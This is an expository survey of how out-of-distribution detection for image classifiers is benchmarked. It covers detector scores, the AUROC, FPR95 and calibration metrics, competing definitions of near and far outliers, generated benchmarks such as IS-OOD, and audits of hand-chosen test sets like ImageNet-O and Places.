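# Generated hard out-of-distribution image benchmarks and how they compare with hand-chosen datasets

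## How out-of-distribution detection is tested

Out-of-distribution (OoD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a trained classifier should not classify, usually because they show none of the classes in its training data. Researchers mostly test it on existing image collections that they pick by hand. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that the usual collections had become too easy. They proposed generating the test images instead, arguing that generated images are harder but still produce much the same ranking of models.

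CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, all of them animals or vehicles. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 a picture from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. None of the ten classes fits a house number, but the network still assigned one of them a probability of 99%, compared with 100% for a photograph from CIFAR-10.

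The cause lies in the last step of the computation. For $K$ classes the network outputs $K$ real numbers, the logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier has no output for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

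### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution data are images from the same distribution as the classifier's training set, and OoD data come from any other distribution. Mukhoti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of OoD data by whether the training labels still apply. A photograph of a dog that has been blurred or redrawn as a sketch can still be correctly labelled "dog", whereas a house number belongs to none of the ten classes. Detection tests mostly use images of the second kind, and "outlier" below means a single image that belongs to none of the training classes.

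Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind a widely used test suite, reported that they could find no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OoD) data in earlier work, so they supplied one for distributions over pairs of an image and its label. Such a distribution is OoD relative to the training distribution if, for any share below 100%, some region holds more than that share of its probability and a vanishingly small amount of the training distribution's. A car is OoD for a dataset of animals because the pair "picture of a car, label car" has zero density there. Papers are inconsistent about whether a blurred picture of a dog is OoD for such a dataset. Zhang and colleagues keep it in-distribution because its label is still one of the training labels, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues treat it as one kind of OoD data.

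### Detector scores

A detector adds a score $S(x)$ and a threshold to a classifier. The score is higher for images that look more like outliers. Images that score at or above the threshold count as outliers, and the classifier handles the rest. Liu and colleagues use only in-distribution data to choose the threshold, setting it so that a high fraction of that data scores below it. This is realistic because whoever deploys a classifier does not have the future outliers in advance. Methods differ mainly in how they compute $S$.

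*Softmax confidence* is the largest of the softmax probabilities, and a low value marks an outlier. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. They found that the confidence is misleading by itself but tends to be lower for outliers than for in-distribution images, and a detector only needs that ordering.

*Softmax entropy* uses all the class probabilities, not just the largest: $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when the probability is spread evenly over the $K$ classes.

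*Energy* is the score that Liu and colleagues put in place of softmax confidence:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature setting, and high energy marks an outlier. With $T=1$, the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the maximum logit. In-distribution images tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. The CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

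*Mahalanobis distance*, a score from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), works on the network's internal activations. Write $h(x)$ for the activations in the layer before the logits, $\mu_c$ for their average over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for a covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

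$$\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The 2018 version also perturbed the image slightly and combined distances from several layers. Later work often uses the one-layer form given here.

*The predictive entropy of a deep ensemble* is the entropy of the averaged softmax outputs of several networks, each trained separately on the same task. It is high when the individual networks' predictions are uncertain, and also when each network confidently predicts a different class. This requires training and running every network; Mukhoti and colleagues use five.

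### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector gives five in-distribution images the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five outliers the scores 0.25, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution image. Five outliers and five in-distribution images make 25 pairs. The outlier at 0.25 scores higher than two in-distribution images, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The outlier therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Random scores would give 50%.

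FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts as in-distribution when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. With only five in-distribution images, the detector has to accept all five to reach 95%, so the threshold must be just above their highest score, 0.70. The detector then also accepts the outliers at 0.25 and 0.60, which are two of the five outliers, so FPR95 is 40%.

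FPR95 depends heavily on the few in-distribution images that the detector scores as most unusual. If the image at 0.70 scored 0.50 instead, AUROC would rise modestly, to 88%, while FPR95 would halve to 20%. The two measures can also rank detection scores differently. When Liu and colleagues used energy instead of softmax confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC got slightly worse, falling from 91.89% to 90.96%.

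*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses "FPR95" the other way round. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and reports the share of in-distribution images wrongly rejected. On the original ten scores, that gives 60% instead of 40%. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because it is the same whichever group one labels positive.

### Calibration error

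Neither measure suits the blurred dog. There the classifier should still answer, and what one wants to know is whether its confidence can be trusted. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. One sorts the predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of images in its bin:

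$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model might classify 100 images. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% but it gets only 45 right, or 75%, so the gap is 20 points. On the other 40, its average confidence is 55% and it gets 22 right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 20, or 12%.

Changes in appearance increase expected calibration error (ECE). Mukhoti and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built on the architecture behind language models. Its ECE was 3.62% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 15.44% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes.

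### Pairing one dataset with another

Testing an out-of-distribution detector requires images from outside the training classes. Earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets instead. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its softmax confidence to score held-out CIFAR-10 test images and scene photographs from another dataset. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 95%. For a classifier trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the outliers included handwritten characters (96%) and letters in printed typefaces (85%).

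The procedure has barely changed since, but researchers now use different pairs of datasets. MNIST is usually paired with Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of 100 other classes, are each paired with the other or with SVHN. Mukhoti and colleagues list ImageNet-O, a set of photographs outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as the standard partner for ImageNet.

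Many detectors have settings to tune, and several earlier papers tuned them on the same outliers they used for the final test, which makes their results less reliable. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues reserve separate outliers for tuning, with classes that do not appear in the test. If a method trains on example outliers, their classes must not appear in the test either. The first version of OpenOOD allowed this overlap, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. OpenOOD v1.5 also sorts its outlier datasets into a "near" group, which is harder, and a "far" group.

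### Saturation

On the simplest pair, MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, even LeNet, a small network of 1990s design, gets an AUROC of 98.87% in the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues. CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 stayed difficult for longer because both contain animals and vehicles. The best published AUROC was around 85% until Fort and colleagues reached 96.23%, using Mahalanobis distance and a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The transformer had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. The same method gave 99.58% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Mukhoti and colleagues quoted these two results as evidence that the popular benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best scores were so close to 100% that a better detector could hardly improve on them.

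| Training set | Outliers | AUROC, ensembles of five convolutional networks (Mukhoti and colleagues) | AUROC, pre-trained Vision Transformer (Fort and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.3–97.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2–91.8% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.3–88.8% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.9–83.3% | 96.2% |

The ranges in the table cover six network designs, scored by predictive entropy. They suggest that the saturation comes more from large pre-trained models than from the datasets, since networks trained only on CIFAR-100 still had plenty of room to improve. A CIFAR-10 truck may also not be very new to a model that has already trained on a vast labelled collection of everyday objects. Labels seem to matter. A transformer pre-trained without them reached 88.78% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, while one pre-trained with them and stopped early,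 at about the same classification accuracy, reached 93.05%.

An AUROC of 96% may not be the ceiling for this task. Fort and colleagues tried it themselves, picking out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and averaged 95.90%. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the data, such as a fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat. But the human AUROC is computed from yes-or-no clicks and the model's from a finely graded ranking, so humans are probably better at the task than a model with the same AUROC. The problem is also not solved in practice, because at the threshold where the transformer catches 95% of the outliers, it wrongly rejects 18.73% of the CIFAR-100 images.

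By 2025 the same pattern had appeared on ImageNet. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and tested it on four common outlier sets. It averaged an AUROC of 97.01% and an FPR95 of 14.27%, compared with 81.63% and 69.61% for plain softmax confidence on a transformer of the same size. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, its AUROC was 99.57%. On OpenOOD's far group the AUROC was 96.21%, but on the harder near group it was only 77.55%, with an FPR95 of 71.68%. The best near-group AUROC that Li and colleagues list is 82.16%, for a method trained on all of ImageNet. (They add ImageNet-O to the near group, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.) Some hand-chosen benchmarks are therefore still difficult, and whether generated ones are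 harder depends a good deal on which hand-chosen set they are compared with.

One detector therefore scores from 77.55% to 99.57% depending on the outliers. Ordinary test accuracy has less of this problem because a held-out test set comes from the same source as the training data, and so estimates performance on further images from that source. Outliers have no such source. Zhang and colleagues formally define the goal of detection as minimising the share of outliers among everything the detector accepts. That share depends on the probability density of the outliers, which is unknown, so every benchmark uses a particular set of images in its place. Since the possible outliers are unlimited, the choice of one set over another needs a justification.

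## What makes an outlier near

Researchers often justify a set of test outliers by how near it is to the training data, since a detector is most likely to miss outliers that resemble what the classifier has learned. But they disagree about what kind of resemblance counts, so the same dataset can be near under one definition and far under another.

### Two kinds of similarity

Mukhoti and colleagues compare images along two axes. Perceptual similarity is how much an image looks like the training data. Semantic similarity is how close it is in what it shows, and for a classifier they take this to depend on whether it shows a training class. For a classifier trained on photographs of dog breeds, the two axes give four cells:

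| | Shows a training class | Shows no training class |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the training data | In-distribution: a new photograph of a beagle | Near OoD: a photograph of a wolf |
| Looks different | Shifted: a beagle drawn in charcoal | Far OoD: a house number |

They also state conditions on probabilities. Write $p(x)$ for the distribution of images and $p(y|x)$ for the probability of each label given an image. All OoD data have $p_{\text{ood}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x)$, and the labels then separate two cases:

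- Distribution shift: $p_{\text{ood}}(y|x) = p_{\text{train}}(y|x)$. The charcoal beagle is an unusual image, but "beagle" is still the right answer.
- Unseen categories: $p_{\text{ood}}(y|x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(y|x)$. None of the training labels is right for the wolf or the house number.

The conditions separate shifted images from the rest, but they don't separate near outliers from far ones, because the wolf and the house number both satisfy the second condition. An inequality between two distributions doesn't show how different they are, so a distance is needed. Mukhoti and colleagues measure distance on the perceptual axis with LPIPS, which is computed from a pretrained network's activations, and on the semantic axis by how much an ensemble of classifiers disagrees.

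### Near in meaning, near in style

Many other papers use "near" for closeness in meaning. Fort and colleagues consider CIFAR-10 near to CIFAR-100 because the classes are semantically similar, and SVHN far. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses the word the same way. Mukhoti and colleagues, by contrast, describe their near outliers as semantically dissimilar to the training data. The two usages are compatible if semantic similarity only means belonging to the same class, but they conflict if it is a matter of degree.

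A third definition of "near" is based on style. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of that test suite, calls outliers near if they differ from the training data only in their classes, and far if they also have an obviously different style. Fashion-MNIST therefore counts as near to MNIST because both have the same plain background, even though clothes and digits have little in common. Yet the two datasets are among the easiest pairs in use to tell apart, even for LeNet, so a similar style is not enough to make outliers hard.

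Papers since then have still defined "near" in different ways. *COOkeD* (2025) keeps the definition by style. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near outliers as "semantically or visually closer", which leaves open how to treat an image that is close in one sense but not the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes them as points that are "similar in some way".

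### Near as another word for hard

Fort and colleagues take the distinction between near and far tasks from work by Winkens and others, in which near tasks are harder. They cite the gap in the best AUROC scores as evidence. Zhang and colleagues treat "near" and "hard" as equivalent. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they grouped the outlier datasets by what the images show. They thought ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too diverse for that, so they grouped its outlier datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, with the difficult ones in the near group.

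Calling outliers "near" because detectors do badly on them is a reasonable way to sort datasets by difficulty, but it is circular to then say that detectors do badly because the outliers are near. The adapted CLIP detector of Li and colleagues also did much worse on the near group than on the far one, so the difficulty carries over to a newer method, but this doesn't show that resemblance to the training data causes it.

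A definition based on difficulty also changes whenever detectors improve. The best AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose sharply even though the images stayed the same. Mukhoti and colleagues object to the terms "near" and "far" because neither has a measure independent of the model.

The confusion log probability, also from Winkens and others, is based on how likely a classifier is to confuse outliers with each training class. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses it to sort pairs of datasets, with a cut-off of 6.5. A pair is far if its lowest and highest class values are both above the cut-off, near if both are below, and "near & far" if they fall on opposite sides. This replaces a judgement with a number, but one that still depends on which mistakes a classifier makes.

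*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) avoids this circularity by leaving the tested detectors out of the grouping. It passes the training set and each outlier set through CLIP and computes four distances between them. Two compare the overall distributions of images, one compares outliers with the average image of each training class, and one compares them with the class names. A clustering algorithm then sorts the datasets into near, mid and far. Three versions of CLIP gave largely the same order for every distance except the one based on class names, so the paper never uses that distance alone.

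The groups depend on the training set. SVHN is in the mid group for the CIFAR datasets but in the far group for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Which detectors work best also depends on the group. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest against near outliers, and scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the outliers got further away.

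### Semantic and covariate shift

Recent papers most often distinguish semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$ with $P(Y|X)$ fixed. Mukhoti and colleagues give the same condition for distribution shift, so their shifted images are covariate-shifted.

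Researchers agree less about semantic shift. Mukhoti and colleagues let both $p(x)$ and $p(y|x)$ change when new classes appear. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, require $p(x)$ to stay the same. Taken literally, this would rule out most new classes, because a distribution of dog photographs gives almost no probability to photographs of teapots. But they test semantic shift with new classes from ImageNet-21K, so their condition is probably best read as an idealised way of saying that the style does not change.

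A cleaner version comes from Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They treat an image as a function of two ingredients, $x = f(s,c)$, where $s$ is the semantic content and $c$ is everything else, such as style and lighting. The label depends only on the content, $y = g(s)$. If $S$ and $C$ are the contents and styles in the training data, then:

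- semantic shift combines a new content $s' \notin S$ with a familiar style $c \in C$
- covariate shift combines a familiar content $s \in S$ with a new style $c' \notin C$

If both are new, the image is far in the sense of the first OpenOOD. This resembles the earlier four-cell table, but the visual axis now measures perceptual similarity, which compares whole images, including the shape and colour of the object. A simple split into semantic and covariate shift puts a wolf and a teapot photographed in the same way into one group, semantic shift in a familiar style. Perceptual similarity can rank the wolf as nearer than the teapot because the wolf looks like a dog.

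What counts as content also depends on the labels. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes "adjacent" outliers, such as a face from the training data with a different expression. This may be a new class for a classifier of expressions, but for a classifier that identifies people it is the same class and only looks different. Long and colleagues point out that snow and beaches are backgrounds in some datasets and labels in ImageNet-21K.

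Many test sets mix the two shifts. Wang and colleagues give the example of Places, a collection of scene images that differs from ImageNet in both classes and appearance. A detector could score well on it by detecting either difference.

### Defining outliers by the deployed model

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject the charcoal beagle. Zhang and colleagues would count it as in-distribution, like the blurred dog, while some others want every change of appearance detected. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) make the answer depend on the classifier. The detector should accept the image if the classifier's prediction $f(x)$ matches the true label $y$, and reject it otherwise.

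Their experiments show that a fixed rule works badly, because accepting every ImageNet-Sketch drawing would let through mostly wrong answers and rejecting every drawing would discard the correct ones. A standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified 24.1% of the drawings correctly, and a CLIP version of the same network classified 35.5% correctly. On ImageNet-R, which has paintings and other renditions, the accuracies were 36.2% and 60.6%, respectively.

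A rule that all shifted images should be rejected also penalises the better classifier. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, softmax confidence accepted 71.6% of the ImageNet-R images for the standard network and 92.3% for the CLIP network. The rule counts every accepted ImageNet-R image as an error, so the CLIP network looks worse, although it classifies far more of these images correctly.

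Under this definition, the correct answers for the detector depend on the classifier. Two classifiers tested on the same drawings have different sets of images to reject, which makes their detection scores hard to compare. Images of unseen classes do not cause this problem. The classifier can only answer with a training class, so it is always wrong and the detector should always reject. The model-specific definition therefore changes little for near and far outliers. It matters mostly for shifted images and for ordinary in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong, which Averly and Chao also want rejected.

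### Cases that strain the definitions

A *wolf* given to the dog-breed classifier is an outlier under all of these definitions. It is also near in meaning, looks and style, so it counts as near under each use of the term. Calling it semantically dissimilar is awkward, because a wolf is more like a husky than a chihuahua is in most respects, and it is outside the training classes only because the labels are limited to domestic dogs.

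An image of dog patches in scrambled order has no correct label. Mukhoti and colleagues found that their generated near outliers for ImageNet look much like this, with pieces of the original classes arranged so oddly that nobody could recognise the whole. They count such images as near OoD because the pieces look familiar but the whole shows no training class. They argue that a useful outlier does not have to show a real object.

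Images with shuffled patches do not fit well into the split between semantic and covariate shift. Shuffling adds no new class, and like blurring, it is the kind of change that usually leaves the label alone. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after two patches are swapped, but it may not after all of them are shuffled, and there is no obvious number of swaps at which the label stops applying. Under the model-specific rule, a fully scrambled image should presumably be rejected, since no prediction can be correct.

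A *training-class object in the background* causes a different problem. Suppose a photograph is labelled "athlete", which is not a training class, but the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, which is. The label makes the image an outlier, yet a classifier that answers "T-shirt" is right about part of the picture. All the formal definitions above assume one content and one label per image, so they don't specify which object determines whether the image is an outlier. Some researchers remove doubtful images from the outliers, as was done for the test set ImageNet-OOD. Long and colleagues object that doing this by hand is slow and depends on personal judgement.

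### The sorites objection

The T-shirt is one of three examples that Long and colleagues use to show that class labels separate outliers from ImageNet classes poorly. Labels can also be nearly identical, as with "African bush elephant", which counts as an outlier, and "African elephant", which is an ImageNet class, or they can overlap, as with "food" and "corn".

The paper that introduced the IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD) benchmark compares deciding when an image counts as an outlier to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. No single grain makes the difference, and the paper argues that there is likewise no precise amount by which an image must differ from the training data to become an outlier. It proposes measuring how far the image has shifted from that data, and IS-OOD sorts images by the degree of shift.

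The measurement uses CLIP, which turns images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. Long and colleagues multiply each list $f$, of length $l$, by a learned orthogonal matrix $W$. The first $l/2$ numbers of the result serve as the semantic part and the rest as the covariate part.

They learn $W$ from text alone. Take a phrase such as "a photo of a wolf", a variant with another style ("a sketch of a wolf") and a variant with another object ("a photo of a teapot"). Writing $t$, $t_{\text{style}}$ and $t_{\text{object}}$ for the semantic parts of the three phrases, $d$ for cosine distance and $\alpha$ for a fixed margin, the training minimises

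$$L_{\text{sem}} = d(t, t_{\text{style}}) - d(t, t_{\text{object}}) + \alpha$$

The semantic part should therefore change little when the style changes and a lot when the object changes. A corresponding loss trains the covariate part to change a lot with style and little with the object. Since CLIP places images near their captions, the same matrix can be applied to images.

To check the separation, Long and colleagues classified ImageNet images using each part alone. The semantic part gave 67.49% accuracy, compared with 70.11% for the full CLIP features, and the covariate part gave 7.31%. The separation is good but incomplete, since the covariate part still did better than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

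The semantic shift of a test image is its distance to the nearest ImageNet image in the semantic part:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} d(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}})$$

The covariate shift has the same form. In practice, the tenth-nearest image is used to reduce noise. About 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K were divided into eight levels on each axis, giving 64 subsets. Eight detectors were then tested on a ResNet-50, with each sufficiently large subset as the outliers.

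### Detectors across degrees of shift

Because ImageNet-21K has few drastic changes of style, Long and colleagues added a synthetic part to the benchmark, called Syn-IS. It has 5,000 generated images for each of the 64 subsets, or 320,000 in all. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 style templates, such as "papercut" and "film noir", to make prompts for SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model. They assigned the levels from the prompts before generating any images, so a synthetic image's level describes its prompt more directly than the image itself.

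The table shows how much AUROC changes, in percentage points, for each additional level of shift. (Long and colleagues report the size of the change; the signs here come from their correlations.)

| Detector | Semantic, real images | Semantic, synthetic | Covariate, real images | Covariate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | +5.59 | +2.33 | −1.95 | +0.23 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.50 | +2.71 | −1.98 | +2.91 |
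| KNN (distance to the nearest training images) | +6.64 | +3.30 | −2.18 | +1.71 |
| GradNorm (size of the network's gradients) | +1.27 | +2.85 | −0.56 | −0.72 |

On real images, semantic distance matters most. Softmax confidence gains 5.59 points per level, or about 39 points between the lowest and highest levels. This is good evidence that outliers close in meaning are harder to detect, and it avoids the circular definition because the distances do not come from the tested detectors. GradNorm and RankFeat hardly respond to semantic distance, so they may rely on other image features.

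On real images in *COOkeD*, an added change of style made outliers slightly harder to distinguish for seven of the eight detectors, although it was supposed to make them easier. This result goes against defining "far" by style. Long and colleagues suggest that moderate changes of style interfere with recognising the content. AUROC rose with covariate shift only on the synthetic set, which has stronger styles, and only for five of the eight detectors.

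The synthetic images were also easier to detect at low semantic levels, which is why most of the semantic slopes are flatter. Long and colleagues suspect that a generator leaves patterns that let a network tell its images from real photographs. This would be a problem for any generated benchmark, because an outlier could be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to what it shows.

IS-OOD still depends partly on convention. Somebody chose the boundaries between its eight levels, and the distances depend on CLIP, which Long and colleagues treat as a fair "referee" because they assume its training covered all the images in the benchmark. The sorites argument also doesn't affect clear cases, such as the difference between a house number and a dog. And someone who builds a dog-breed classifier may have a good practical reason to want wolves rejected, however similar they are to dogs.

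Computing an AUROC requires labeling each image as an outlier or not, and IS-OOD labels every image in a subset as an outlier, even at the lowest semantic level. Softmax confidence averaged an AUROC of 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the subsets with larger semantic shifts. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to doubtful labels, but more distant outliers would be easier to detect even if every label were perfect. The AUROC alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a detector scores lower for accepting an African bush elephant as an African elephant, just as it does for accepting a wolf as a husky.

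## How hand-chosen test sets are built and what they contain

The number of test outliers with doubtful labels depends on how researchers assembled the set. To build outlier sets for ImageNet, researchers have filtered images with a classifier, reused collections made for other purposes, and selected classes by name or by difficulty.

### ImageNet-O

Early tests for ImageNet classifiers borrowed datasets of textures or scenes, some of which look so different from ImageNet that local image statistics alone give them away. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, objected to this and built ImageNet-O, whose outliers look more like ordinary ImageNet photographs. One example is the T-Rex, which is not an ImageNet class but looks a lot like the triceratops, which is. They built the set in three steps:

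1. They downloaded the full ImageNet collection of roughly 22,000 classes (most papers call it ImageNet-21K) and deleted the 1,000 classes that ImageNet classifiers train on.
2. They ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images and kept those that it assigned to a training class with high confidence.
3. They picked out visually clear images by hand, which left 2,000.

The in-distribution data are photographs from 200 of the 1,000 classes. The same paper introduced ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 images that show training classes but that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Unlike ImageNet-O, it tests classification rather than outlier detection.

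Hendrycks and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that are real outliers, and recall is the share of all outliers that the detector flags. Chance level for AUPR is the share of outliers in the test, here 2,000 out of 12,000 images, or 16.67%. With softmax confidence, ResNet-50 got 16.2%, which is unsurprising because the set consists of its own mistakes. Other networks did little better. A larger version, ResNet-152, got 18.0%, and a Vision Transformer called DeiT-base got 24.8%.

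*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) casts doubt on whether the difficulty carries over to other models. It tested 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O, and every other model did better than ResNet-50, many of them quite well. The paper concluded that the set is strongly biased against ResNet-50 with softmax confidence. Pre-training may explain part of the disagreement, because some of the models had trained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the ImageNet-O images. Hendrycks and colleagues had advised against such training for this reason. But pre-training can't explain all of it, since a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K still reached only 21.86%. Whatever the cause, ImageNet-O is a poor way to compare ResNet-50 with other networks.

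### Textures and Places

Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues collected the Textures dataset in *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) so that computers could learn to describe surface patterns. They started with 98 English words for textures, then dropped those that were not really visual and merged near-synonyms, which left 47, including "banded", "freckled" and "cobwebbed". They then downloaded about 100,000 images from Google and Flickr. Crowd workers removed poor images and any that were not almost entirely filled by a texture. After further votes and checks, each word had 120 images, for a total of 5,640.

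None of this involved ImageNet. A texture word also doesn't specify which object has the texture, so an image labelled "striped" may well show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class. Some of the words nearly match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed" with "honeycomb" and "cobwebbed" with "spider web".

The Places set used in outlier tests is a subset of Places365, a large scene collection. In 2021, Huang and Li selected 9,822 images from 50 scene categories that they considered absent from ImageNet. But hayfields contain hay, and many underwater scenes show a coral reef or a scuba diver, all of which are ImageNet classes. Huang and Li also made a similar subset of iNaturalist, with 10,000 images of 110 plant species.

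### Selecting classes by distance or difficulty

*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which selects whole classes by their meaning. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, and the benchmark measures the distance $d(u,k)$ between two classes by the length of the path between them. For each candidate class $u$ from ImageNet-21K, the total distance to the ImageNet classes is

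$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u,k)$$

Sorting the candidates by $D$ gives an "easy" set of 1,000 distant classes and a "hard" set of 1,000 close ones, each with 50,000 images. The selection uses no classifier, so the benchmark avoids ImageNet-O's bias. A weakness is that $D$ sums over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a candidate can have a large total even if it is almost identical to one of them.

Galil and colleagues instead build a separate benchmark for each classifier. They also start from ImageNet-21K and remove the ImageNet classes, along with any class above or below one of them in WordNet. For example, they remove "bear" because ImageNet has "brown bear". They also remove duplicates and classes that usually appear together with an ImageNet class, such as "pool ball", which appears with "pool table".

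Each remaining class keeps 200 images, 150 for estimating its difficulty and 50 for the test. The difficulty of class $c$ for a classifier is its average confidence $\kappa$ on the 150 estimation images:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in c} \kappa(x)$$

They sort the classes by $s$ and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list. Eleven evenly spaced windows, from lowest to highest confidence, become severity levels 0 to 10. At level 10, all 525 models performed close to chance.

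Most classes appeared at every level for at least one model, so whether a class is hard depends a lot on the classifier. A few classes were hard for nearly every model. All the models labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which they closely resemble.

The levels can also show that a detection method helps only in some conditions. For the best model, a large Vision Transformer, replacing softmax confidence with ODIN, a modified softmax score, raised AUROC by only 0.4% at level 0 but by 9% at level 10.

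The drawback is that two classifiers at the same level are tested on different images. Galil and colleagues argue that the classifiers' scores are still comparable. They found that the best models ranked in a similar order across levels, as long as they all used the same confidence score.

### The NINCO audit

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked how many of the supposed outliers in these sets show an object from an ImageNet class. They searched 400 random images from each set for objects from any of the 1,000 classes, including in the background. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

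| Test set | What it consists of | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes from 50 categories | 59.5% |
| Species | Living things outside ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 1,000 classes distant in WordNet | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 1,000 classes close in WordNet | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues | Filtered ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
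| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that people labelled as outliers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Two other sets built from ImageNet classes had 26.9% and 32.1%. With 400 images per set, the larger figures have a sampling error of about ±4 to 5 percentage points, so the broad order is reliable, but the difference between ImageNet-O and Textures may be due to chance.

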